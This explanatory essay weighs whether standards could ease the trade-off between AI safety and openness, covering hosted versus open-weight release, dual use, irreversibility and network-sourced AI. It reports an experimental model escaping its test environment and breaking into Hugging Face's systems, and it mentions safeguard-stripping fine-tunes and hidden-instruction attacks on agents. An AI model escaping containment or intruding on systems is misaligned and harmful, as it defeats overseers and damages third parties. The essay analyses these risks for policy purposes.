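# Are the trade-offs between AI safety and openness artificial, and could technical standards remove them?

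## What is traded between safety, capability and access

Developers of artificial intelligence can keep a finished model on their own computers and let customers send it requests, or they can publish it as files that anyone can copy. Most discussions of this choice assume that safety and openness conflict, because a company can act against misuse only if it keeps control of its model. A smaller camp thinks the conflict is largely artificial. In its view, developers face only these two options because today's systems offer no others, and shared technical standards could make a third possible. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy technology, argues along these lines in *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs to read its own breach logs*, which starts from an incident where commercial models refused to help the company Hugging Face examine a break-in on its own systems.

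### Ways of releasing a model

A language model has three main ingredients: the training data, the code that prepares the data and trains the model, and the weights, which are the numbers that training produces. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the weights hold what the model has learned. Producing them is expensive, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has them and a suitable computer can run and alter the model.

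A hosted model, which most people call closed, stays on its provider's computers, and customers reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (a channel through which one program sends requests to another). *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) explains that users of a closed model send in text and get text back, but cannot see the procedure in between, which may involve several models and further processing before and after them. In return, they need no special hardware. The provider keeps a good deal of power over the model and its use. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor use, cap requests, spot odd activity, cut off accounts, investigate abuse, withdraw the model, and update its safeguards (the refusals, filters and other measures that guard against misuse).

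An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Users can keep confidential material on their own machines, fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples), and keep using it after the developer has moved on. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists similar benefits in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and adds that some safety research, including part of its own, needs the weights. But none of the controls available to a model's host work on a downloaded copy. A site such as GitHub can take the files down, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere. The developer also cannot make people install a corrected version.

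Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, developers of open-source AI must release the training code as well as the weights, along with either the training data or a detailed account of how the data was assembled. The Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment that would be impossible with weights alone. Working with Olmo, a model from the research institute Ai2, researchers put new information into the training data and observed how the model memorised or forgot it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves the term "fully open source" for releases that include the complete data. Such models are rare on either definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires. The best-known "open" models,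 including DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM, are all open weights under the classification in Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026).

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out seven levels of access, from models that a firm keeps entirely to itself, through chat services and programming interfaces, to downloads with and without restrictions on use. At one of the middle levels, customers can fine-tune a model without holding its weights. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) go further in *Untangling AI Openness* and treat the openness of each component separately.

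A published file is also of little use to someone who cannot run it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates release (which parts a developer makes available) from access (whether people can use them in practice). Access in this sense depends on computing resources, technical usability and how well the model serves the purpose. Some open-weight models run on a personal device, while others need specialised hardware (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). In the developer survey that Mozilla reports, open models reached live use 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and 27% of respondents named infrastructure or computing costs as an obstacle. A small office with no technical staff may well find a hosted model behind a web page more accessible than one it has to run itself. Openness is therefore one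 way to increase accessibility, meaning how many people can use, study or adapt a model, and on what conditions.

### Three claims under one name

"The safety trade-off" can refer to any of three claims, each of which requires separate evidence: that making AI safer reduces its capability, that making AI safer makes it less accessible, or that openness makes AI less safe.

Researchers call the loss of capability from making a model safer the safety tax, or alignment tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it, for models that reason step by step, as any drop in measured reasoning performance after safety training. If a model solved 80 problems in 100 before the training and 76 after, the tax is four points. If it solves 80 or 82 after, the tax is zero. The size of the tax seems to depend a good deal on the training method. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*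 (2026) traces part of it to making a model imitate complete answers that it did not produce itself. This changes the whole response, including passages that have nothing to do with safety, and so disturbs general reasoning. The paper's method trains the model on its own answers and concentrates the changes on the passages that decide whether an answer is safe, which improved the balance between safety and reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the ordinary training data and reports only a marginal effect on general capabilities. A survey of the field, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), finds that the existing studies measure different aspects of the problem and do not justify assuming an unavoidable loss. This trade-off has little to do with openness, because a developer can either host or publish a model whether or not safety training has reduced its capability.

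The claim about accessibility concerns who may use a capability that the model still has. The models that refused Hugging Face's request were capable of analysing its logs. OpenMined attributes the refusal to a limit on what the provider could check about the request. Safeguards reduce access whenever they block honest users along with dangerous ones, and so does restricting a model to approved users. Anthropic released two models in June 2026, offering Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, according to the German broadcaster DW.

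Where openness reduces safety, it does so because publishing a model permanently ends the host's control over it and lets people remove its safeguards. How much that matters depends on the model and on what is already available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* allows that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the added risk. Assessors use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. In July 2026, AISI found that the leading open-weight models it tested performed as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Keeping the strongest models hosted and safeguarded has therefore recently given cyber defenders only some extra months.

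The claims about accessibility and openness are different. If a provider replaces a clumsy filter with a better one and publishes nothing, its model becomes more accessible without becoming more open.

### When a trade-off is artificial

A trade-off is artificial if a feasible change in technology or institutions would give more of one good and no less of the other. Each option for releasing an AI system can be described by a pair (a, r), where a is the access it gives and r is the risk it creates. The trade-off at (a, r) is artificial if another feasible option (a′, r′) gives more access for no more risk (a′ > a and r′ ≤ r) or equal access at less risk (a′ = a and r′ < r). If no feasible option does either, the trade-off at that point is real, and anyone who wants more access has to accept more risk.

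Take an invented model that is good at finding flaws in software, and a hundred security teams with honest uses for it.

| Option | Honest teams served, of 100 | Serious misuses a year |
|---|---|---|
| Host it and refuse anything that looks like an attack | 40 | 2 |
| Host it and relax the refusals for teams whose identity the provider has checked | 70 | 2 |
| Host it with no refusals | 80 | 12 |
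| Publish the weights | 95 | 20 |

A provider that refuses everything suspicious faces an artificial trade-off, because with identity checks it could serve thirty more teams at no extra risk. Once it has the checks, dropping the refusals would serve ten more teams but bring ten more misuses, and publishing the weights would serve twenty-five more teams but bring eighteen more misuses. Judging by the table alone, those trade-offs are real. Whether the trade-off between safety and openness is artificial therefore depends on the policy a company already has, and each side of the debate can cite a true case.

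Much of the dispute is about what counts as "feasible". An option is feasible only if people could build and run it with known methods at a price somebody would pay. If attackers can pass the identity check as easily as honest teams, the figure of 2 misuses in that row is unrealistic, and the provider that refuses everything may be doing as well as it can. The table also simplifies access and risk. People need different kinds of access, so it may be impossible to rank two options. A researcher who needs to examine the weights, for example, gains nothing from a better hosted service, even if many other customers do. Risk is even harder to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that successive releases, each with an acceptable marginal risk, can compound into a large total, which a table of single releases cannot show.

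### Causes, and what a standard can reach

Whether a better option is feasible depends on the obstacle, which can be a physical fact, missing information, or a commercial or legal choice. Weights are data, so a copy works as well as the original, and a developer cannot delete one from someone else's computer. Information is missing when the provider does not know who is asking or why, or when the public does not know what a model can do. Companies and governments make the commercial and legal choices, and could make different ones. For instance, developers withhold training data to protect a competitive lead. They also have little reason to help customers leave. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) lists economic incentives among the things that discourage platforms from letting people move their data and applications easily. The result is a silo, a system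 that customers can combine with another company's only on the owner's terms.

These causes can combine, as they did in June 2026. The US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. That was a legal choice, which the government soon revised, and about two weeks later Fable 5 was available worldwide again, according to Fortune (2026). The order named only foreigners, but Anthropic shut out every customer to be sure of complying, DW reported. Presumably it had no quick way to tell which customers were foreign. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's commentary, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told AI companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. If so, Anthropic's American customers lost access because the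 company lacked information about who they were. The order could work for a physical reason too, since no government could have switched off a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

A technical standard is a published specification that separate makers agree to follow so that their products work together or can be measured in the same way. Web pages open in any browser, for example, because browsers and websites follow the same standards. Once someone has copied a model's files, no standard can recall them. At most, a standard can influence the decision to publish, for example by setting tests that a model should pass first. Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that developers had no commonly adopted standard of this kind.

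Standards are more promising where information is missing, because part of what is missing is often an agreed way to state it. A standard could specify how a security team proves that certain logs come from its own machines, or define a test whose results mean the same thing for every model. Somebody would still have to establish that a claim made in the standard format is true. Standards affect commercial choices indirectly. Common formats make it cheaper to change or combine suppliers, which weakens silos, but a company that profits from a silo can decline to use them. Standards can also divide a market. Faveri and colleagues give the example of the rival mobile-phone standards GSM and CDMA, under which large firms such as Nokia and Qualcomm thrived in the 1990s and early 2000s while small handset makers could not afford to support both.

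Faveri and colleagues divide interoperability into two kinds. Technical interoperability connects the infrastructures of separate systems, services or platforms, for purposes such as managing data and improving user experience. It lets separately built systems exchange data or requests in agreed formats and act on them. Regulatory interoperability is "intentional overlap and consistency between rules", as when several countries write the same standard into their regulations. It is meant to ease trade, lower barriers for new firms and stop multinational firms from shopping around for a lenient regulator. Faveri and colleagues class standards as soft law, alongside certifications and codes of conduct, but standards can also have legal effect. In the European Union, a system that meets the official European standards will be presumed to comply with the AI Act, and China makes its domestic standards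 mandatory.

Technical and legal compatibility can exist without each other. Two companies' systems may be able to exchange requests even though an export order forbids one company to serve the other's customers. Two governments may also accept the same safety test for models that cannot exchange files. A hosted service with identity checks would need both kinds of compatibility to work across borders. Foreign security teams would need a format for proving who they are, and both countries' rules would have to let the provider act on that proof.

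## The view that closed systems create the trade-off

OpenMined thinks policymakers have mistaken a limitation of today's systems for a fact about AI. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, from August 2026, bases this argument on a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. During an internal security test at OpenAI, an experimental model escaped its testing environment and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's security team contained the intrusion, then asked leading hosted models to analyze the logs. The models refused because the logs were full of attack code, which the providers' safeguards are designed to block. The team then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

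Today's dominant architectures seem to give control either to the provider or to whoever runs the weights, so the provider loses any control that users gain. OpenMined argues that policymakers and buyers see only this trade-off, and so conclude that more openness must mean less control and that stronger control requires more centralisation. But letting somebody use a resource is different from handing it over. If AI systems kept the two apart, each organisation that supplied data, a model or computing power could set conditions on its own contribution, and others could still find and use it.

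In the Hugging Face case, the provider would have received verifiable evidence that the logs came from machines under Hugging Face's control and that an authorised team was investigating an incident. It could then have considered a narrow exception to its safeguards. A provider could accept such evidence without changing how it builds or distributes its model, so the incident is a stronger argument for verification than for a new architecture.

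OpenMined's own review of the law also complicates its account of policymakers. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models whether a company hosts or publishes them. It exempts some free, open-source releases from certain duties, unless the model presents a "systemic risk". China's main rules on generative AI apply to public services in China regardless of how the developer distributes the model. Neither law treats open and closed models as opposites. OpenMined acknowledges that the difference is in enforcement, because regulators have more leverage over a company that hosts a model than over one that has published a model people have already downloaded.

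### AI from a network of sources

OpenMined calls its alternative "network sourced" AI, and *What Is "Network Sourced" AI?* compares it with two other futures. In the first, a few companies absorb every document, dataset and eventually private message into their models. Privacy is treated as an inefficiency, and researchers and journalists lose their reason to find things out, because a model will take whatever they publish. In the second, the present muddle continues, with data owners putting up paywalls and making legal threats while developers look for ways around them.

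OpenMined wants a future in which information stays in private repositories and the people responsible for it release limited insights on their own terms. The essay likens this to titration, in which a chemist adds one liquid to another in controlled amounts. A hospital might release inferences from its medical scans without releasing the scans, or a newspaper might share the evidence behind an article without the article.

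The governing principle is attribution-based control, under which data sources choose which AI outputs they support and users choose which sources they rely on. OpenMined's 2025 position paper, *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, explains why developers cannot provide this control by either hosting a model or publishing it. A hospital that gives its records to a developer loses control of every later use of them. It can support all of the model's future answers or none, and most data owners choose none. Publishing the weights does not help, since control then passes to everyone who downloads them. The paper proposes replacing the model file, which people can copy, with a live network that would query each source's data where it is stored and use cryptography to enforce the source's conditions. According to the paper, this "resolves the false choice between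 open and closed source AI".

OpenMined expects data owners to join because they could refuse particular uses and earn money from others. It claims in its paper that this would unlock a million times as much data. That figure looks inflated for language models, since by the paper's own estimate people produce about 3,500 times as much text in a year as the largest training sets contain. That much extra text would still be a strong incentive for developers.

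Standards matter here because the parts of such a network would belong to many organisations. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, Trask and Strahm of OpenMined ask the US government to repeat what it did for the internet. They want the defence research agency DARPA to assemble a working system, the National Science Foundation to subsidise early users, and the standards institute NIST to lead on technical standards. Their model is TCP/IP, the shared rules computers use to exchange data over the internet. They doubt that leading AI companies have the right incentives to build a shared network themselves. *What Is "Network Sourced" AI?* gives standards bodies a later role, after a first generation of systems that relies on technical guarantees alone. In both proposals, standards are meant to spread the new architecture, which is supposed to ease the trade-off.

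### Companies that keep their systems apart

Faveri and colleagues argue that developers build most AI systems inside corporate silos, so one company's agent (a program that carries out tasks for a user) cannot work directly with another company's agents or platforms. They say this denies users a choice, weakens competition and stops outsiders from building on existing systems. Their statement in November 2025 that AI systems had no meaningful way to connect directly was overstated, because Anthropic and Google had already published protocols for linking agents to tools and to one another. But they have a point about large companies' programming interfaces, because each company writes and closely controls its own, whereas an open standard would give every developer the same terms.

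Faveri and colleagues think the market is unlikely to produce open standards by itself, because they expect incumbents to keep their systems closed. They suggest that governments could require such standards by law or encourage them through public purchasing, tax benefits and grants. They would also give users rights, including the right to move their personal data to another AI agent and to have their agent work with other companies' platforms. Their suspicion of incumbents is a little surprising, since the research was funded by Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm.

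This is mainly an argument about accessibility. If Faveri and colleagues are right, silos leave people with fewer and worse options than they could have, but connected systems could still be less safe than separate ones. They also suggest that AI platforms may stress "existential" risks as a tactic, to keep policymakers away from ordinary questions of competition and users' rights. Even if some companies do this, the risks they warn about could still be real.

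A more recent version of the argument comes from Krikorian (2026), chief technology officer of Mozilla. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, he argues that power is moving to the "harness", the software around a model that determines what an application can access, remember and do. In his example, two developers take the same open model, and one builds a scam-call operation while the other builds a nurses' advice line. He writes that the large laboratories are closing off their harnesses, and that they profit from closed harnesses because customers find them hard to leave. An open-weight model is then little help to a customer whose records are in one vendor's format. Krikorian advises developers to store those records in portable formats and to keep a second model ready for use.

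Krikorian also questions how much safety a closed model provides. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", because nobody can monitor a published model for abuse or revoke access to it. Krikorian answers that a laboratory can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. He adds that most of the laboratories publishing the strongest open-weight models are beyond the reach of the US government.

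The reply is convincing when the attacker is a foreign government or a well-organised gang that can run a large open model itself. It is weaker for an ordinary criminal, who may well prefer a hosted service because it is easier to use. It also depends on open models being able to do whatever the attacker needs. During the months when only hosted models have a dangerous capability, revoking access can still limit misuse.

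### Safety that comes from openness

Some advocates see openness as a way to make AI safer. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) concludes that openness "can enhance safety" by letting outsiders examine models, letting many people fix problems, and bringing more cultures into oversight. It reports on the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety, a meeting of more than 45 people that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. Staff of Hugging Face, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral helped write the paper, as did academics and campaigners.

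Outside scrutiny works better when researchers can see more. The paper's example is Gemma Scope, a published set of tools that break a model's internal activity into features people can try to interpret. Partial access also helps. Some measures of how well a system separates harmful from harmless text need its probability scores, which several commercial interfaces do not supply. But scrutiny does not always require the weights. The paper also cites outside researchers who tested Perspective API, Google's hosted filter for abusive comments, without having a copy of it, and found that it seemed to block more content in German than in other languages.

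A developer who controls the whole system also avoids surprises when a provider updates its model, because the developer can keep a version that works. Critics of open weights worry about this same permanence, because it also lets somebody keep a dangerous version.

The convening's other argument is about shared tools. Hosted models usually come with some filters, while developers who use open models often have to find and add their own. François and colleagues compared twenty filters and guardrail packages, thirteen of which handled only English. Many of the tools do not work together. Developers of safety datasets also divide harm into different categories, so anyone who wants to combine two datasets may have to relabel them. A standard set of categories would make this relabelling unnecessary, and a standard format for reporting results would let developers compare filters without testing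 each one. Mozilla and Columbia have since launched ROOST, a project that builds and maintains open-source safety tools.

The paper cites a precedent from computer security to answer the objection that attackers can also use open tools. It quotes the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which says security specialists generally believe that publishing their tools helps defenders more than it helps attackers, many of whom would get the tools anyway. How far the precedent extends to AI models is uncertain, because a capable model may give an unskilled attacker more help than an ordinary security tool does.

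The convening did not try to settle that. It focused on accidents and on misuse by people with little skill, and left out sophisticated attacks by experienced adversaries. François and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that careless deployment, casual abuse and well-meant mistakes account for many of the most pressing risks. They may be right, but critics of open weights worry most about the sophisticated attacks.

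The paper also describes trade-offs that better tools would not remove. Filters slow a system down, block some harmless requests and miss some harmful ones. A developer can adjust how readily a filter triggers, but reducing one kind of error increases the other. Agents that browse the web present a similar choice. Convergence's agent Proxy could take any action and had no defence against instructions hidden in the material it read. OpenAI's Operator required users to supervise it actively on sensitive sites such as email, which made it safer but less independent.

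### Earlier statements for openness

Mozilla and its allies disputed the choice between safety and openness well before OpenMined offered a mechanism for avoiding it. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared in 2023, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit, and gathered 1,821 signatures. It conceded that malicious people could abuse open models, but said the same was true of proprietary technology and called openness "an antidote, not a poison". Days later, Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023) proposed a course between unbridled optimism and existential fear, based on regulation, competition and open source. It admitted that open source would not solve everything and that companies could twist it to gain more power.

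In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, urged the White House and Congress to be very cautious about regulating the publication of open models (Mozilla, 2024). A US government report that year recommended against restricting open weights at that time but left room to do so later. *Reclaiming "Open AI"* (2024) then looked for a technical way to avoid the trade-off. It said that closed hosting gives some protection against misuse but encourages monopoly and threatens privacy, and it argued that a model could be open to use and still earn money for its owner.

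The Mozilla statements rejected the idea that tight control is the only safe course. This position is easier to defend than the claim that a standard could provide all the benefits of openness without reducing safety.

### The strong claim and the weak claim

Standards can remove the trade-off if the strong claim is true, but can only shrink it if only the weak claim is true. For the hypothetical model that finds software flaws, the strong claim requires a way to release it that serves about as many honest teams as publishing the weights and allows as few misuses as hosting it with identity checks. The weak claim requires only some improvement on what providers do now.

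OpenMined's position paper makes the strong claim and relies mostly on the new architecture. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* goes further and traces many of AI's risks, from hallucinations to loss of control, to the absence of attribution-based control. The August 2026 article is less consistent, since it describes "a way past these trade-offs" but ends its worked example with a provider that might grant one exception. François and colleagues make a weak claim, since they expect open tools to improve safety while trade-offs remain. Faveri and colleagues also make a weak claim, but theirs is more about choice and competition than about misuse. Krikorian doubts that closing a model makes it much safer in the first place, so his argument doesn't depend on either claim. Özcan and colleagues also reject a simple choice between open and closed, but they accept that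 openness can be dangerous. They would let developers release weights in tiers, according to how much safety the developers had demonstrated.

The strong claim first requires that developers can divide a model by source without making it much worse. The position paper lists three assumptions that still need testing: that a network can separate common knowledge from source-specific knowledge, that developers can divide the source-specific part by source, and that they can recombine the pieces efficiently. Trask and Strahm are more confident, and write that the components exist and are "waiting to be assembled".

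The evidence in the position paper is mixed. A privacy technique that OpenMined hopes to use for the separation cut accuracy from 98.3% to 90% on a simple test of recognising handwritten digits. But the paper also cites RETRO, a model that looks things up in an outside database and matched the much larger GPT-3. GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the comparison is weak evidence that a divided model could keep up with the leading systems of 2026.

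The claim also requires that sources can withhold the capabilities that matter for safety. In OpenMined's design, a common part of the model holds grammar, logic and other widely shared knowledge, for which attribution matters less. The ability to find flaws in software probably belongs there too, since a model learns to program from a vast number of sources. If so, no single source could withdraw it, and whoever ran the common part would have the power that a host has today. OpenMined suggests that cryptography could divide such power among a group, but the group would still have to decide whom to serve and would find it just as hard to tell defenders from attackers.

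Finally, the strong claim depends on people being unable to get what they want outside the network. Krikorian counts two million open models on Hugging Face, many of which run on a laptop, and a network's conditions do not bind anyone who runs one of these models outside it. A network that keeps weights at their source would also be less open than a download, because researchers who need to examine or alter the weights could not do so.

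The weak claim requires much less. Some refusals must result from missing information, honest users must be able to offer proof that attackers cannot easily fake, and providers must be able and willing to act on it without too much burden. The Hugging Face case seems to meet the first condition. We cannot tell from the incident whether the others hold, because nobody tried using such proof.

OpenMined concedes that hosting has "real advantages" that open-weight models do not offer, since a host keeps some controls and can be held legally responsible. It sees the problem as the provider's position as a gatekeeper. OpenMined also admits that its approach would not necessarily have prevented the intrusion. Hugging Face could not tell which model had attacked it until OpenAI publicly identified the model five days later, and there is no obvious reason why an escaped model would carry a label.

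The article also acknowledges risks in systems that draw on several models. The software that directs requests can send confidential material to the wrong provider, one model's output can manipulate another, and investigators may not be able to tell which contributor caused a harmful answer. Users can also get around safeguards by picking the least restricted model. A standard that made models easier to combine would also make this easier, unless every model in the pool enforced similar limits.

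## The view that the trade-off comes from the technology

Many researchers and some companies think the conflict between safety and openness comes from the technology itself. A model is a file that anyone who has it can copy, and its capabilities are as useful to criminals as to honest people. A technical standard changes neither fact. People who take this view combine three arguments, about irreversibility, dual use and asymmetry. The arguments have different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

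### How the worry changed

An early version of the worry concerned a race between developers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took openness to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas promptly. He expected its effects to be mostly good in the short and medium term, but he was concerned about the period around the arrival of advanced AI. If rival developers share their code and methods, they will be more closely matched, and one that pauses to take precautions may lose its lead. Winning could then become incompatible with any safety method that slows development or reduces performance.

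Bostrom also touched on what became the dual-use argument. He wrote that developers could make an exception to openness for something like the code of autonomous weapons, but that basic AI research mostly produces techniques people can apply to almost anything.

By 2023 the question was whether to publish trained models. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) recommended against unrestricted release of the most capable models. It proposed staged release or gated access instead, which would preserve many of the aims of open source.

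Anthropic is the best-known company on this side in 2026. In July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. A week later, OpenAI and Google had signed an open letter supporting open weights, which left Anthropic on its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Dario Amodei then set out Anthropic's position in a statement that is milder than its critics suggest. He opposes a ban and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks open-weight models with dangerous capabilities may carry more risk than hosted models, but he wants to determine whether a particular model does so through mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, hosted or published.

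### Irreversibility

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor, patch or withdraw the model, so it cannot undo the release if it later discovers a danger. AISI made this argument in July 2026, writing that these options "are lost permanently" on release. If the model has dangerous capabilities, the risk of misuse is also permanent.

The model also changes after it leaves the developer. Toh and Jain point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that a safety evaluation covers one model, but other people then retrain it, compress it, merge it with other models or put it inside an agent. Nobody has to test the resulting versions before using them, and some would fail tests that the original passed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies that build a published model into their products also inherit its flaws. A host can label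 everything its model produces with a watermark, but people who run a downloaded model can skip that step, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

A standard could require developers to publish a monitoring tool or an update channel with every model, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) observes that anyone who had the model could easily switch either one off. The same paper reports that people were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, and OpenAI could not have reversed that release.

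A developer cannot undo the publication of a model, but publishing may still be worth the risk. Suppose that publishing a certain model brings benefits worth 10 units more than hosting it. If the model turns out to be dangerous, publishing also causes 200 units of harm that a host could have prevented. The developer could first host the model for six months, losing 1 unit of benefits to the delay, and publish it only if no danger appears. The table gives the expected value of each policy compared with hosting the model permanently, assuming that the trial reveals any danger.

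| Policy | If danger is 10% likely | If danger is 0.1% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | −10 | 9.8 |
| Host for six months, then decide | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Never publish | 0 | 0 |

With these invented figures, irreversibility is a good reason to wait only if the danger is fairly likely. The value of waiting also depends on how many of the dangers the trial reveals. If it revealed only half, waiting would be worth about −1.5 in the 10% case, and the developer should never publish.

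Z.ai tried a short version of this in August 2026. For two weeks it held back the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face used, because the new model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights under a permissive licence. Two weeks is enough to find dangers that specialists can provoke quickly, but probably not those that appear only after thousands of people have adapted the model.

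The harm from an open model may also be easier to reverse than its release. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025) concedes that open models may be impossible to withdraw, but argues that developers are only one line of defence. Banks can block suspicious transactions, security firms can repair software, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. Once a browser's maker has fixed a flaw and people have installed the update, a model can no longer exploit that flaw to attack them.

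The essay also argues that governments should restrict open models only when the evidence of unacceptable risk reaches a minimum level of confidence. This rule is reasonable for most products, which a regulator can withdraw once the evidence arrives, but it works less well for model weights, because evidence that arrives after publication comes too late. The essay partly answers this objection by accepting that governments could require independent evaluations before release if necessary.

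### Dual use

Some capabilities are useful for both defence and attack. A security team looking for flaws in its own software does much the same work as an attacker looking for a way in, so a model that can do this work for the team can also do it for the attacker. Publishing the model's weights gives the capability to everyone, and no file format or protocol can separate defenders from attackers once people run the model on their own machines. A provider that hosts the model might be able to limit the capability to defenders, but only if it can tell who is making each request.

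This is a sound argument that publishing helps attackers. Whether publishing makes the world less safe depends on whether attackers gain more than defenders, which may differ from one field to another. The open letter of July 2026 asserted that broad access helps defenders more. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, giving biology as an example. A sufficiently capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly and with widely available materials. He writes that defence would take years even in the best case, as it did in Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop Covid vaccines.

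The balance in computer security is less obvious. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders outnumber attackers, own far more computing power and control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before anyone else sees it. In his view, skilled attackers gain less because they can already break into any organisation they choose by traditional means. He adds that AI tools for deceiving people have existed for years without transforming crime. Saxe thinks the outcome depends on who adopts the new tools, and how fast. His argument is weakest here, because a hospital with an old network and no security staff may take years to benefit from a tool that a gang can use immediately.

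Both sides can cite events since August 2026. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview in April as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that the company restricted access to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. They judge that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the same kind, with safeguards so lax that it significantly increases what malicious people can do. They accept that defenders can benefit too.

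*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) revisits Lambert's claim in early autumn that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos in April. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. That was before "Black October", a run of critical flaws disclosed in widely used software, along with reports of a major theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Lambert still largely stands by his view, but says he is nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word.

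A rise in disclosed flaws is ambiguous evidence, because it would be expected whether defenders were using AI to find and repair old mistakes or attackers were finding them first. Lambert cites a test in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in the Firefox browser, though a real attacker would still have had to bring victims to the site. The record so far does not fit a prediction of immediate disaster, but it covers only a few months and provides no evidence about risks in biology.

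### One copy is enough

The asymmetry argument is that an attacker needs only one capable model without working safeguards. Protection against that attacker therefore depends on the least restricted capable model that anyone can obtain, however well most developers behave.

Suppose ten developers can each build a model with some dangerous skill, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping it hosted and well guarded. The chance that all ten do so is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A voluntary standard would therefore probably fail here even if nine in ten firms adopted it, although that would be a success in most industries. People have also fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

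The argument is strongest when a single determined attacker could do enormous harm. With many kinds of abuse, the harm depends more on how many people take part. If most people who are tempted to harass somebody use whatever app is already on their phone, safeguards in the popular apps will prevent a good deal of harassment even though an unrestricted model exists elsewhere.

An attacker also has to be able to run the copy. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that the largest open models need substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk from them lies mostly with well-resourced attackers. But people can rent the computing power, which lowers this barrier. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack on a company network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, compared with roughly $85 for the closed models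 in its comparison. Retraining a very large model would still take more skill than renting one.

Asymmetry also weakens the case for restraint by any one developer. If a single release is enough, everyone else's caution achieves little once somebody has published a comparable model. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica, who doubts that restricting American developers would keep such capabilities from malicious people elsewhere. A July 2026 commentary in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to strengthen their computer systems instead.

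Amodei concludes instead that testing has to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too. Without such an agreement, restraint mainly gives defenders more time. Open models trail closed ones by a few months on cyber tasks. That delay helps defenders who can repair their systems within those months, but it is much less useful against a threat that takes years to prepare for.

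### Access that narrows as capability rises

Toh and Jain turn these arguments into a rule for who may use which models. They think the debate about open and closed models confuses how capable a system is with who may have it. They would rather contrast access that ignores capability with access that narrows as capability rises. Publishing everything makes a tutoring model for schools and a model that can attack a power grid available on the same terms. Toh and Jain would keep the tutoring model free to download but restrict the more dangerous one to users who have identified themselves and can be held accountable for how they use it.

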